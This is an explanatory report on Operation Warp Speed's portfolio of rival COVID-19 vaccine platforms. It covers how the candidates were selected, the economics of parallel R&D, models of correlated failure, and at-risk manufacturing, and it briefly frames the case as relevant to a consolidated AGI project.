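# Operation Warp Speed's portfolio of rival vaccine platforms

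## How vaccines were developed before 2020, and how Operation Warp Speed was set up

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government programme that paid private companies to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. It also supported treatments and tests, but most of the money went to vaccines. It began on 15 May 2020 and ended in February 2021, when a White House team took over its work. The programme backed six candidates, meaning individual companies' vaccines that regulators had not yet authorised. The six used three platforms, which are general technologies for delivering a vaccine's target to the immune system that developers can reuse against different diseases. A portfolio is a set of candidates that one funder backs at the same time and chooses so that they are unlikely to all fail together. The government also paid for at-risk manufacturing, in which companies built capacity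 and made doses before trials had shown whether the vaccine worked, so the money would be lost if it didn't.

Two of the six vaccines reached the public in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. The fastest earlier vaccine had taken four years to develop, according to STAT's *Operation Warp Speed pledged to do the impossible*. Some of the difference came from the programme and some from earlier research.

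### The usual sequence, and why firms follow it

Vaccine development normally runs one step at a time. In the exploratory stage, scientists pick a target on the pathogen and design a vaccine against it. They then test the vaccine on cells and animals to see whether it is safe and provokes a protective immune response. Trials in people follow, and GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Congress's auditors, gives their usual sizes. In phase 1, fewer than 100 healthy volunteers receive the vaccine, mainly to check safety and side effects at rising doses. Phase 2 takes a few dozen to several hundred people and looks for early signs that the vaccine works. Phase 3, the large final trial, enrols several hundred to thousands of volunteers and compares disease in vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Its main result is the vaccine's efficacy, the proportion by which it reduces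 cases compared with placebo. The company then applies for a licence to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the manufacturing process as well as the trial data.

This process takes about a decade, and most candidates never complete it. In *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (2013), Pronker, Weenen and colleagues analysed 605 candidates that 188 firms had in development between 1998 and 2009. They calculated that the average vaccine needed 10.71 years from the start of preclinical work and had a 6% chance of reaching the market. Animal work took a year and a half, each of the three trial phases took between two and a half and three years, and regulatory review took more than a year. The heaviest losses came between phase 2 and phase 3. The averages hide wide variation. Pandemic influenza vaccines took 8.5 years, while HIV vaccines took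 at least 17 and none won approval. Pronker and colleagues treat the overall figures as only an indication.

A later estimate is slightly higher, partly because it counts from a later stage of development. *The State of Innovation in Vaccines and Prophylactic Antibodies for Infectious Diseases* (2024), from the biotechnology industry's trade body, BIO, puts the chance of approval at 11% for a vaccine that enters phase 1. At that rate, six independent candidates would give a roughly even chance of at least one approval, since 1 − 0.89⁶ is about 0.50. The 11% figure may be too low for COVID-19, because many of the vaccines in the average targeted much harder diseases. But the calculation for six candidates is too optimistic in another respect, because candidates are seldom independent. In a shared failure, a single cause defeats several supposedly separate approaches at once, and adding more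 candidates with the same weakness does not help.

Vaccine development becomes more expensive as it progresses. *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* gives a cost of $31 million to $68 million for taking one vaccine from preclinical work to the end of phase 2a, the early part of phase 2, assuming nothing fails. ASPE, the policy-analysis office of the US health department, puts the average cost of bringing a new vaccine to the American market at $886.8 million. These figures are not strictly comparable, but the late stages plainly account for most of the cost. The IMF (2020) cites research costs of $200 million to $500 million per successful vaccine, including spending on failures, and a further $500 million to $1.5 billion to build and maintain the plant that makes it at scale.

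Two vaccine companies told GAO that they go step by step partly because each phase is costly, especially the later ones, and each helps the firm judge whether the next will succeed. Suppose a firm is about to start phase 3 and can build a $1 billion plant either now or after the results. Pronker and colleagues found that candidates at that stage have about a two-in-three chance of success. At those odds, building now carries an expected loss of about $330 million, in return for about a year of earlier sales. For a candidate just entering phase 1, with an 11% chance, the expected loss is $890 million, which a company's board would probably not accept.

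In a seminar talk published by Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Alex Azar summarised how a drug company handles a molecule: "Study, learn a bit, wait, invest." Azar was US health secretary from 2018 to 2021 and had previously headed the American division of the drug company Eli Lilly. A company makes only as much material as its trials need, and leaves scaling up until it knows that it has a product. Scaling up is difficult because a process that works in a 20-litre bioreactor may not work in a 2,000-litre one. Azar recalled that experienced manufacturers lost a batch because foam had formed at a filter, and they could not explain why.

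Another reason for vaccine makers to be cautious in early 2020 was that the epidemic might end before they finished a vaccine. The SARS outbreak of 2003 and the Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016 had both subsided before anyone finished one. Public funders then moved their money elsewhere and left manufacturers with losses. A company that hurried in 2020 could reasonably expect to lose funding and money in the same way.

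### How the four platforms work

The officials who ran Operation Warp Speed considered four vaccine platforms. All four direct the immune system at the spike, a surface protein that the COVID-19 virus uses to enter human cells, but they differ in how the spike gets into the body.

An mRNA vaccine carries the instructions for making a viral protein rather than the protein itself. The instructions are a strand of messenger RNA, the molecule cells use to build proteins. The developer synthesises a strand that encodes the virus's spike protein and encloses it in a lipid nanoparticle, a tiny particle of fat that the strand needs to get into cells. The strand stays in the cytoplasm and never enters the nucleus, where the cell keeps its DNA. The cell makes the spike protein, and the immune system responds with antibodies and T cells. Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and BioNTech used this platform.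 Its main appeal is speed, because a developer can begin with a genetic sequence and needs no cell culture to make the product. In early 2020, however, no regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine, and nobody had manufactured one on a large scale.

A replication-defective viral vector is a harmless virus that carries genetic material into cells. The developer takes an adenovirus, one of a family of viruses that cause common colds, alters it so that it cannot reproduce, and inserts DNA that encodes the spike. The vector delivers this DNA to the cell's nucleus, and the cell then produces the spike but no new adenovirus. Janssen, the vaccine arm of Johnson & Johnson, used a human adenovirus. AstraZeneca, working with the University of Oxford, used one from chimpanzees. GAO counts this platform, like mRNA, among those that had not yet produced a licensed vaccine. That classification is a close call,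 because Janssen had already used its vector in an Ebola vaccine that people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda received during the outbreak of 2018 to 2020, and that the European Commission later approved.

The manufacturer of a protein subunit vaccine makes the spike protein in cultured cells (insect cells, for both of the programme's candidates), whereas the other platforms rely on the body's own cells to make it. The purified protein is injected with an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Novavax used this platform, as did Sanofi in partnership with GSK. It was already established in licensed vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus, but growing and purifying a protein takes longer than synthesising a strand of RNA.

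The remaining platform, the attenuated replicating vector, also uses an engineered virus, but this one can still multiply. Developers remove what makes the virus cause disease and add the gene for the spike protein. After injection, the virus infects some cells, copies itself and spreads to others, so a small dose produces a lot of spike protein and one injection may be enough. Merck's Ebola vaccine, which the FDA approved at the end of 2019, is of this type. None of the six candidates that the programme eventually backed used this platform.

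In early 2020, two of the four platforms had already produced licensed vaccines, but the two that promised the most speed had not. Using several platforms gave some protection against the failure of any one technology, but all six candidates targeted the spike protein and would have failed together if it had been the wrong target. Including a vaccine made from the whole inactivated virus, like those the Chinese companies Sinovac and Sinopharm were developing, would have reduced that risk somewhat. But makers of such vaccines have to grow the dangerous virus in bulk, and GAO notes that the three platforms in the final portfolio saved time and avoided a safety problem by not requiring that step.

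### The head start

The choice of the spike as a target rested on years of research into the proteins of earlier coronaviruses, including those that cause SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Researchers knew that antibodies against the spike could block infection. They also knew that the spike is unstable and changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, so a vaccine can easily present it in a form against which antibodies are of little use. By 2013, work on another virus, RSV, had shown that locking such a protein in the shape it has before fusion produced a stronger immune response. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and their collaborators then did the same for coronaviruses. They reported in 2017 that replacing two neighbouring amino acids in the spike with proline, a stiffer one, held the protein in its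 original shape, raised the yield and improved the immune response.

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new virus in the second week of January 2020, and vaccine designers could make the same two substitutions almost at once. Five of the six candidates in the programme, all but AstraZeneca's, used the stabilised design. It came from publicly funded research that rival companies could all use. As a result, five supposedly separate candidates shared a piece of protein engineering, which turned out to be sound.

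The mRNA platform had a longer and more difficult history. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a comparison of health research in seven countries, describes years of painstaking and sometimes discouraging work in American institutions, notably the University of Pennsylvania, where the biochemist Katalin Karikó spent much of her career. Most of the early funding was public. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* adds that the vaccines also depended on decades of research into lipid nanoparticles and ways to keep mRNA from breaking down. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, as the work moved closer to a product, the main funder of mRNA vaccines against viruses was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of the health department that pays for medicines against epidemics and biological attacks. BARDA had also supported Janssen's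 adenovirus technology.

Azar told Penn LDI that NIH scientists had a vaccine design by 13 January 2020 and gave it to Moderna, which had worked with the government on mRNA for about a decade. Moderna's phase 1 trial began on 16 March. *The Covid-19 Vaccine-Development Multiverse*, a 2020 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the six months between the first published sequence and the phase 1 results with a typical three to nine years. It attributed the difference to prior knowledge of the spike protein and to platforms that could turn a sequence into thousands of doses.

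Operation Warp Speed did none of this work, because it did not yet exist when Moderna's first volunteers received their injections. BioNTech had also started on its own vaccine in mid-January. Any contribution the programme made was to the later and more expensive stages. Even with the head start, only large trials could show whether a vaccine would succeed. Animal experiments with earlier SARS and MERS candidates had raised the worry that a vaccine might make lung disease worse, and nobody knew how long protection would last.

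### From two awards to a programme

The federal government began funding vaccine candidates before it had a plan for the money. The Department of Health and Human Services fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* lists awards of $456 million for Janssen's candidate on 30 March 2020 and up to $483 million for Moderna's on 16 April.

Azar dates his change of mind to a telephone call with Johnson & Johnson at the end of March. The company and the government were each putting in about half a billion dollars. He asked when the vaccine would be ready, how many doses the government would get and at what price, and learned that the deal covered none of these things. He concluded that the industry would take far too long if left to set its own timetable, and gathered the department's senior scientists to review all its COVID-19 projects together. He then told the planners to disregard budget limits.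 "Take money off the table" is the wording he gives in Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*. The government had just spent $2 trillion on pandemic relief, so almost any sum that brought a vaccine forward looked small by comparison. Azar calls the programme the biggest achievement of his life, and hindsight may have coloured his account, though the cost comparison does not depend on his memory.

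Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary in charge of preparedness, and Peter Marks, the director of the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, turned this into a proposal. On 12 April they sent Azar a memo on "Project Warp Speed". They proposed to develop a safe and effective vaccine, produce enough for every American who needed it, and make it broadly available by October 2020. Their model was the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and they wanted a team from many disciplines and sectors that would bring the existing efforts "under a single authority".

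The Manhattan Project, usually invoked as an example of concentration, also spread its effort across rival methods. D'Souza and Snyder point out in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that its managers did not know how best to enrich uranium, so they built large plants for three different methods, none of which anyone had tried at that scale, and in the end used some output from each. One authority can run several approaches at once, so Kadlec and Marks's request for a single command did not imply a single vaccine.

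The public learned of the plan on 29 April, when *Trump's 'Operation Warp Speed' Aims to Rush Coronavirus Vaccine* (Armstrong and Jacobs, 2020) reported that the government hoped to cut development time by as much as eight months and that taxpayers would bear much of the risk of failure. By then Kadlec had changed "Project" to "Operation" to reflect the military's role. In late April the health department removed Rick Bright, the director of BARDA, from his post. Bright filed a whistleblower complaint alleging retaliation, which the department denied. His criticism was still in the news on 15 May, when President Trump launched the programme in the White House Rose Garden. Trump made the Manhattan Project comparison himself, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Introduces 'Warp Speed' Leaders to Hasten Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020) reported. The October deadline had been dropped, and the official goal was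 now 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

### Leadership, money and legal powers

The programme was a partnership between the health department and the Department of Defense, under a memorandum of understanding. Azar says that Mark Esper, the defence secretary, offered the partnership by saying that the health side had the brains and the military had the brawn. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of research at GSK, became chief adviser and led the science. General Gustave Perna, who ran the US Army's supply organisation, became chief operating officer. Slaoui would now help to choose products from the industry he came from. KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed’s Quest to Defeat COVID* identified him as a board member of Moderna, which had won its federal award only a month before. He left the board when he took the job.

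They led a rather small organisation. BloombergQuint's *Inside Operation Warp Speed’s $18 Billion Sprint for a Vaccine* describes it as a mechanism for coordinating companies and government bodies rather than an agency as such. The companies kept control of their products and remained responsible for developing, manufacturing and licensing them. The FDA stayed outside the chain of command and judged the results separately. So the "single authority" of the April memo covered money, logistics and priorities, while the technical work stayed with six rival developers or partnerships.

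Congress had directed almost $10 billion to the effort, according to HHS. D'Souza and Snyder trace most of it to the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, which provided $6.5 billion for BARDA and $3 billion for NIH. This was a large sum for vaccine research. On the IMF's upper figures, a successful vaccine and its factories cost about $2 billion, so $10 billion would pay for five. But it was small next to the pandemic's other costs, at about 0.5 per cent of the relief spending that Azar had in mind. The budget later grew along with the contracts.

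The money allowed the programme's managers to run all the usual steps side by side and start industrial manufacturing long before anyone knew whether a vaccine was effective. According to the fact sheet, this "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". The claim is fair as long as the trials remain as large and as strict as before, and it was up to the FDA to insist on that.

Several legal powers made the pace possible. The departments avoided many of the slow federal purchasing rules by using "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts whose terms the two sides negotiate for one project. By the end of 2020 they had used these agreements to commit about $8.8 billion of roughly $13 billion for vaccine development and manufacturing, according to GAO. The Defense Production Act allowed officials to give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies, and by December they had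 put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. Because the government had declared a public health emergency, the FDA could also issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which temporarily permits the use of an unlicensed product, without first completing a full licence review.

Liability was the remaining obstacle. A company that gives a new vaccine to hundreds of millions of healthy people risks lawsuits that could cost far more than it earns. In March 2020 Azar used the 2005 Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act to shield manufacturers, distributors and vaccinators from claims over COVID-19 products, except in cases of wilful misconduct. People with serious injuries could apply to a federal compensation fund instead.

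D'Souza and Snyder observe that under these arrangements the programme spent its money with fewer of the usual checks against waste and fraud. They think this is easiest to defend in an emergency, when delay does more harm than overspending. By the spring of 2020, most people in Washington accepted that the pandemic was an emergency.

### AGI and a consolidated effort

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at practically all cognitive work. A consolidated AGI effort would replace several competing developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, with a single national or international project. Competing developers may try different methods on their own, whereas a single project may rely entirely on one. Operation Warp Speed is a natural case to study because it had one funder and one command but still paid for several vaccine approaches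 at once.

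## May to August 2020: choosing candidates on different platforms

Operation Warp Speed officials planned to back eight candidates, two on each of the four platforms. Slaoui and Hepburn (2020) described the plan in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in late August. By then, six of the eight places had gone to named companies. Matthew Hepburn was the programme's director of vaccines.

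They gave several reasons for the mix. A vaccine might prove unsafe, ineffective, too hard to make in bulk, or late, and two vaccines built on different technologies were less likely to have the same problem. One platform might also suit older people while another suited children. The programme needed as many as 300 million doses by the middle of 2021, so a second or third successful vaccine would still be useful. Slaoui expected some candidates to fail, and told Science (2020) that the programme needed "six or eight" vaccines partly because some of them "may or will hit the wall".

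### The criteria and the six candidates

A candidate had to use one of the four platforms and meet three further criteria:

- Its developer needed solid animal data, or early trial data, suggesting that it would be safe and would work.
- With the programme's help, it had to be able to enter a phase 3 trial between July and November 2020 and produce an efficacy result by mid-2021 at the latest.
- Its platform had to allow fast manufacturing, and its developer had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

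Two of these three criteria concern speed and volume. A better vaccine that would arrive in 2022 did not qualify.

Slaoui and Hepburn published the criteria after the programme had announced all six candidates, and the government had made its first awards to Janssen and Moderna before the programme existed. Their article therefore can't show that officials applied these criteria before choosing. *Science* noted in September that critics had attacked the programme for saying too little about how it made decisions.

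The table combines the progress that Slaoui and Hepburn reported in late August with dosing and storage details that GAO collected the following January.

| Developer | Platform | Stage in late August 2020 | Doses | Long-term storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | mRNA | Phase 3 since 27 July | 2 | −25 to −15°C |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Phase 3 since 27 July | 2 | −80 to −60°C |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Replication-defective vector | Phase 3 abroad, US trial imminent | 2 | 2 to 8°C |
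| Janssen | Replication-defective vector | Phase 1, with phase 3 due in mid-September | 1 | 2 to 8°C, or −20°C for up to two years |
| Novavax | Protein subunit | Phase 1 complete, with US phase 3 due by the end of September | 2 | 2 to 8°C |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein subunit | Animal studies, with phase 1 due in early September | 2 | 2 to 8°C |

The six candidates were at different stages. Moderna and Pfizer were already injecting volunteers in phase 3, while Sanofi and GSK had not yet tested their vaccine in people and had about three months to get from a first injection to a phase 3 trial if they were to meet the November limit. The candidates also differed in storage and dosing. Pfizer's needed special freezers for long storage, while four of the others would keep for months in an ordinary refrigerator or were expected to, and Janssen's needed only one injection. These differences gave the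 programme some protection against distribution problems as well as biological ones.

### The platforms with no candidate

Slaoui and Hepburn wrote that the remaining two candidates would enter trials soon. These were to use the fourth platform, the attenuated replicating vector, but the programme never announced a candidate that used it. A presentation by Slaoui listed a seventh vaccine only as "TBD", according to Endpoints News' *Covid-19 roundup*. It was to be a single-dose live attenuated vaccine, possibly taken by mouth. BNN Bloomberg reported that this description matched a vaccine Merck was developing.

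Merck had two single-dose candidates. It was developing one with the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, a non-profit research organisation, using the design of its successful Ebola vaccine. The government gave the partners $38 million for research, The New York Times (2021) reported, but neither candidate received the large-scale support that went to Moderna or Johnson & Johnson. The programme's leaders watched both closely, according to Fortune (2021). Merck abandoned both in January 2021 because they produced only a weak immune response in early trials, although they seemed safe.

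The most likely reason for the empty places is the timetable. Merck's candidates were still in early trials two months after the programme's deadline for starting phase 3, so they would have failed the second criterion even with better results. BNN Bloomberg had described the fourth platform as older and more proven than the others. In this case a platform's track record was a poor predictor of success, since the mRNA vaccines were the first to succeed despite having no track record.

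Officials also left out inactivated whole-virus vaccines. China had three in large trials by September 2020, and *Science* suggested to Slaoui that he was leaving "an egg out of the basket for political reasons". The programme had said from the start that it would not consider vaccines made in China. Slaoui replied that his reasons were scientific. In the early 1960s, an inactivated vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus, had made the disease worse in recipients. He also disliked the idea of growing trillions of live virus particles in 20,000-litre tanks when newer methods avoided the risk, and he said he would have made the same choice at his old company.

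The safety argument about the tanks is good. The RSV argument is a weaker reason for excluding only inactivated vaccines, because researchers had similar worries about other kinds of coronavirus vaccine, and the programme dealt with those worries by testing. An American or European company could also have made an inactivated vaccine, so the ban on Chinese products doesn't settle whether the platform should have been excluded.

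Slaoui and Hepburn gave no reason for leaving out DNA vaccines, which deliver the genetic instructions as DNA without a virus to carry them. *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine* notes that developers can make both DNA and RNA vaccines quickly from a genetic sequence, which is useful in a pandemic, but that no regulator had licensed either type for people. The programme accepted that drawback for RNA. Officials may have thought DNA less promising than RNA, as some economists did at the time.

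### Nelson's case for parallel research

The idea of paying for several approaches at once came from military research. Nelson (1959) developed it in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and republished the work in a journal in 1961. He proposed that a funder run rival projects side by side during the early, cheap stages of development and then choose between them. This would work best when the funder wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

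Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. The test flight shows which of two kinds of design it is. A good design, which has a 40% chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. An air force that builds a single prototype has to finish whatever it gets, so on average it spends

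10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million

and waits 58 months. If it builds two prototypes, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%. The average cost falls to $88 million, even though the air force has paid for an extra prototype, and the average wait falls to 50.8 months. A third prototype raises the cost slightly, to $90.8 million, and brings the wait down to about 46 months. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice.

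Scherer objects that Nelson compared building several prototypes at once with building only one, and overlooked building them in turn. An air force that tries up to three designs one after another, and stops when it finds a good one, spends only $80.4 million on average but waits 65.7 months. Vaccine companies normally choose this slower and cheaper course. Scherer also thinks a flat charge for each month of delay is too crude, because the buyer loses the benefit the finished product would have brought that month. The larger that benefit, the more approaches are worth running in parallel. By January 2021 COVID-19 was killing 300,000 people a month and reducing the world's output by about $500 billion a month, so by Scherer's reasoning the case for speed was very strong.

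Operation Warp Speed followed Nelson in running rival projects side by side, but extended this to the most expensive stages, backing all six candidates for phase 3 and factory production. GAO reported that by the end of January 2021 every candidate except Sanofi and GSK's had entered phase 3, and five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing. Slaoui said in BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) that the government carried 80% or 100% of the financial risk for five of the six companies.

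In Nelson's example this would have wasted money. Taking two prototypes to completion costs the air force $180 million on average and delivers its aircraft no sooner than dropping one after the test flights, which already show which design is better. But early vaccine trials are much less informative than those flights. *Science* suggested to Slaoui that by September 2020 more or less every candidate worked in monkeys and none had shown a serious safety problem. He said he would have stopped any candidate that failed in monkeys or made the disease worse, but none had. So the early results gave him little reason to prefer one of the six to another. Only the phase 3 trials could show which ones worked, and waiting for their results before starting production would have delayed the first doses by months.

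The programme could also use more than one successful vaccine, because the government needed hundreds of millions of doses. Nelson's air force, by contrast, needed only one good fighter and had little use for a second finished design. Scherer notes that parallel work becomes more attractive when extra successes have value of their own.

Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* allows that a buyer might do well to develop several systems completely, test them, and only then award a production contract to the best. Operation Warp Speed went further by starting production before the tests were over. The nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project. According to Scherer, its managers began with five ways of producing material for a bomb, each of which they expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Opinion about which was best changed several times between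 1940 and 1943. If the managers had chosen one method early, they might well have chosen the centrifuge, which was among the favourites in December 1941. Within a year they had cancelled the centrifuge plant because they could not make the method work.

With Merck's vaccines, Nelson's original advice worked as he intended. Early trials showed that they were not worth pursuing, and the government had spent only $38 million. It could have afforded to test many more candidates this way. At $68 million each, the upper estimate for taking a vaccine through the first part of phase 2, twenty candidates would have cost about $1.4 billion, roughly a tenth of what the government had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020. The obstacle was time, because a candidate that started late could not have reached phase 3 by November.

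### How much protection the platforms gave

Six candidates offer much less protection if they are likely to fail for the same reason. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, built a model that takes this into account. They are a group of economists who studied during 2020 how governments should buy vaccines. In their model a candidate succeeds only if no problem arises at any of four levels:

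- all vaccines, for instance because something about the virus makes it hard to vaccinate against;
- the platform, such as RNA;
- the subcategory within the platform, such as mRNA enclosed in lipid nanoparticles;
- the individual candidate.

The chance that a candidate succeeds is the product of the four probabilities. To succeed, a candidate must have a good trial result, and the company must win approval and reach large-scale production quickly.

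The economists based their probabilities on past records and on conversations with experts. In August 2020 they put the chance of no problem at the level of all vaccines at 0.9, and at the subcategory level at 0.8. For the platform they used 0.8 for viral vectors, protein subunits, attenuated viruses and inactivated viruses, 0.6 for RNA, and 0.4 for DNA, which they considered more experimental. The figure for the individual candidate depended on how far it had got: 0.14 before human trials, 0.23 in phase 1, 0.32 in phase 2 and 0.5 in phase 3. An mRNA vaccine in phase 3 therefore had a chance of

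0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216

or about 22%. A viral-vector vaccine at the same stage had about 29%.

Suppose that a government backs six mRNA candidates, all in phase 3 and all in the same subcategory. The chance that at least one of the six avoids a problem of its own is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. But all six still depend on the same platform and subcategory, and on a vaccine being possible at all, so the chance of at least one success is

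0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.43.

More mRNA candidates would hardly help, because the first three numbers multiply to 0.432 regardless of how many candidates there are. Six vector candidates have a higher chance of success, 57%, because the platform is more likely to work.

Now suppose the government backs two candidates on each of three platforms, as Operation Warp Speed did. If a vaccine is possible at all, the chance that at least one of the two mRNA candidates succeeds is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.36, where 0.75 is the chance that they don't both have problems of their own. The chance is 0.48 for each of the vector and protein pairs. The chance that all three pairs fail is 0.64 × 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.17. The overall chance of at least one success is 0.9 × 0.83, or about 74%.

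The table compares the figures for these portfolios with those a planner would calculate by treating every candidate as independent. It also includes the eight candidates the programme originally wanted. All the figures assume that every candidate is in phase 3 and that each platform's candidates share a subcategory.

| Portfolio | Chance of at least one success, if candidates were independent | Chance with shared failures | Average number of successes |
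|---|---|---|---|
| Six mRNA | 77% | 43% | 1.3 |
| Six vector | 87% | 57% | 1.7 |
| Two on each of three platforms | 84% | 74% | 1.6 |
| Two on each of four platforms | 92% | 82% | 2.2 |

A planner who ignored shared failures would choose six vector vaccines over the mixture of platforms, and would get slightly more successes on average. But the chance that every candidate failed would be 43%, compared with 26% for the mixture, and total failure was the outcome the government most wanted to avoid.

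On these figures, leaving the fourth platform empty lowered the chance of success by about eight percentage points, to 74%. Two inactivated vaccines would have made up the whole difference, since both platforms have the same 0.8 in the model. Two DNA vaccines would have raised the chance to about 78%. No portfolio can exceed 90%, because in the other 10% of cases no vaccine works.

The example overstates the real programme's chances, because only three of its candidates were in phase 3 in August. If each candidate is given the value for the stage it had reached, with Novavax counted as phase 1, the model's estimate of the chance of at least one success falls to about 63%. That leaves a substantial risk that every candidate would fail.

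The probabilities are informed guesses, and the results were better than they implied. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the successes may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated either the candidates' chances or how correlated their outcomes were. One year's results aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. If the outcomes were strongly correlated, the success of several vaccines is weaker evidence of good selection than it seems, because most would work if any one did.

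### Six candidates or twenty-seven

The economists also used the model to calculate how many candidates a country should back. For the United States, backing 27 gave the greatest benefit after subtracting the cost of factory capacity. The calculation assumed that capacity costs $10 for each course of vaccine per year and that early investment brings vaccines forward by three months.

The best number of candidates changes with the assumptions but stays well above six. It rises to 30 if early investment saves six months, or if candidates in the same subcategory are more likely to fail together. It falls to 25 if individual candidates are half as likely to fail, to 18 if capacity costs twice as much, and to 12 if capacity costs four times as much.

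Half the ideal budget would still bring most of the benefit, however. The United States would back 18 candidates and gain $775 per person instead of $923, or 84% of the full benefit, while the world as a whole would get about 80%. This is because the first few candidates do most to raise the chance that something works, and extra factory capacity saves less time the more of it a country already has. Doubling capacity halves the time needed to vaccinate everyone, but doubling it again saves only half as much time. In the model, the second half of the American budget is still worth spending, because it costs about $85 per person and brings in about $148.

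The figure of 27 is probably too high as practical advice. The model includes the cost of factory capacity but not of trials, and 27 phase 3 trials with 30,000 volunteers each would have needed 810,000 people, plus the clinics and staff to follow them. The basic version also assumes that a country can buy unlimited capacity at a fixed price, although many experts in 2020 thought there were hard limits on how much anyone could build in time. The buyer in the model also commits to every candidate at the outset, so it can't learn from the leaders before paying for the rest. Nelson thought the chance to learn in this way made parallel work economical. Ahuja and colleagues say they meant the model to guide the size and scope of a portfolio, not particular purchases.

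Read that way, the analysis still suggests that, with six candidates, the government was more likely to have backed too few than too many. Public discussion in 2020, however, often treated the programme as extravagant because it was paying for vaccines that might be thrown away.

### What the six had in common

The model includes only one cause of failure shared by all platforms, the 10% chance that no vaccine works. It omits the risk that the spike protein, which all six candidates used, might be a poor target. The portfolio's maximum chance of success was therefore somewhat below 90%, depending on the size of that risk.

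Five of the six, all except AstraZeneca's, also used the same stabilised version of the spike, which has two substitutions, at positions 986 and 987 in the protein. Descriptions that the consumer group Public Citizen collected from the developers show the same substitutions in Moderna's mRNA vaccine and Novavax's protein vaccine.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there had been a 10% chance of a hidden flaw in the stabilised design that would have defeated every vaccine using it. The 74% chance of success from the worked example would then drop to about 70%, or to 67% if AstraZeneca had used the design too. AstraZeneca's different spike would therefore have raised the chance of success by about three percentage points. Slaoui and Hepburn do not mention spike design among the things they tried to vary, so this benefit may have been accidental.

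More variety in the spike design would have been hard to justify. The developers used the same design because the evidence for it was good, and requiring different spikes would probably have made some of the vaccines worse. NIH credits the design with making possible all four of the COVID-19 vaccines that became available in the United States. Sharing it raised each candidate's chance of success, but it also meant that a flaw in the design could affect them all.

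The common target also carried a risk that would remain after the trials, because if the virus's spike changed enough, every vaccine in the portfolio would lose some of its effect at the same time. When BioCentury asked Slaoui about this in January 2021, he thought it would be hard for the virus to escape. The vaccines present the whole spike, he said, so the body makes antibodies against many parts of it, and T cells recognise many more. In HIV, by contrast, one exposed loop of the surface protein can vary enormously. Slaoui based his prediction on the structure of the protein, a month after the first vaccinations, and it applied equally to all six candidates.

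## July to December 2020: paying for doses before the trial results

Between July and October 2020 the government signed a contract for 100 million doses with each of the six developers. None of them had yet shown that its vaccine worked. Officials wanted doses in storage by the time the trials ended, so that vaccination could start within days of an authorisation.

### Why a firm would wait

A company that builds a factory before its trial results arrive takes the whole risk, but most of the benefit of speed goes to people who avoid illness and to businesses and schools that reopen sooner. *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the capacity to make one course of vaccine a year was worth about $6,200 to the world, including about $1,000 from having that capacity three months sooner. Manufacturers received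 between $6 and $40 a course, because political and social pressure holds vaccine prices far below their value in a pandemic.

Ahuja and colleagues assumed that capacity costs $10 per annual course, and in their model an mRNA candidate in phase 3 has a 22% chance of success. With those figures, building now has an expected public benefit of 0.22 × $1,000, or $220 per course. But a firm that waits can sell the same doses at the same price three months later, so building now gains it very little and exposes it to an expected loss of 0.78 × $10, or $7.80. The firm would therefore turn down an investment whose expected benefit to everyone else is about 22 times its cost. The $1,000 is an average, and extra capacity would be worth somewhat less, but the difference is far too small to change the result.

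A higher price would not give a firm a reason to deliver vaccines faster. Athey and colleagues give the example of a firm with a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. It receives $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but finishing in a month requires 12 times as much capacity, so taking a year is more profitable. Competition normally counteracts this because faster suppliers take customers from slower ones, but in a pandemic every successful vaccine maker can sell all it produces.

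Penalties for late delivery are also weak. AstraZeneca supplied only a third of the 300 million doses it had agreed to deliver to the European Union by a set date. The EU asked a court for €10 per dose for each day of delay, but the judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total. A penalty that matched the real cost of the delay would have bankrupted the company. Very large bonuses for speed might tempt firms to sacrifice quality. They would also depend partly on luck, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, because a firm cannot control how quickly its trial volunteers catch the disease.

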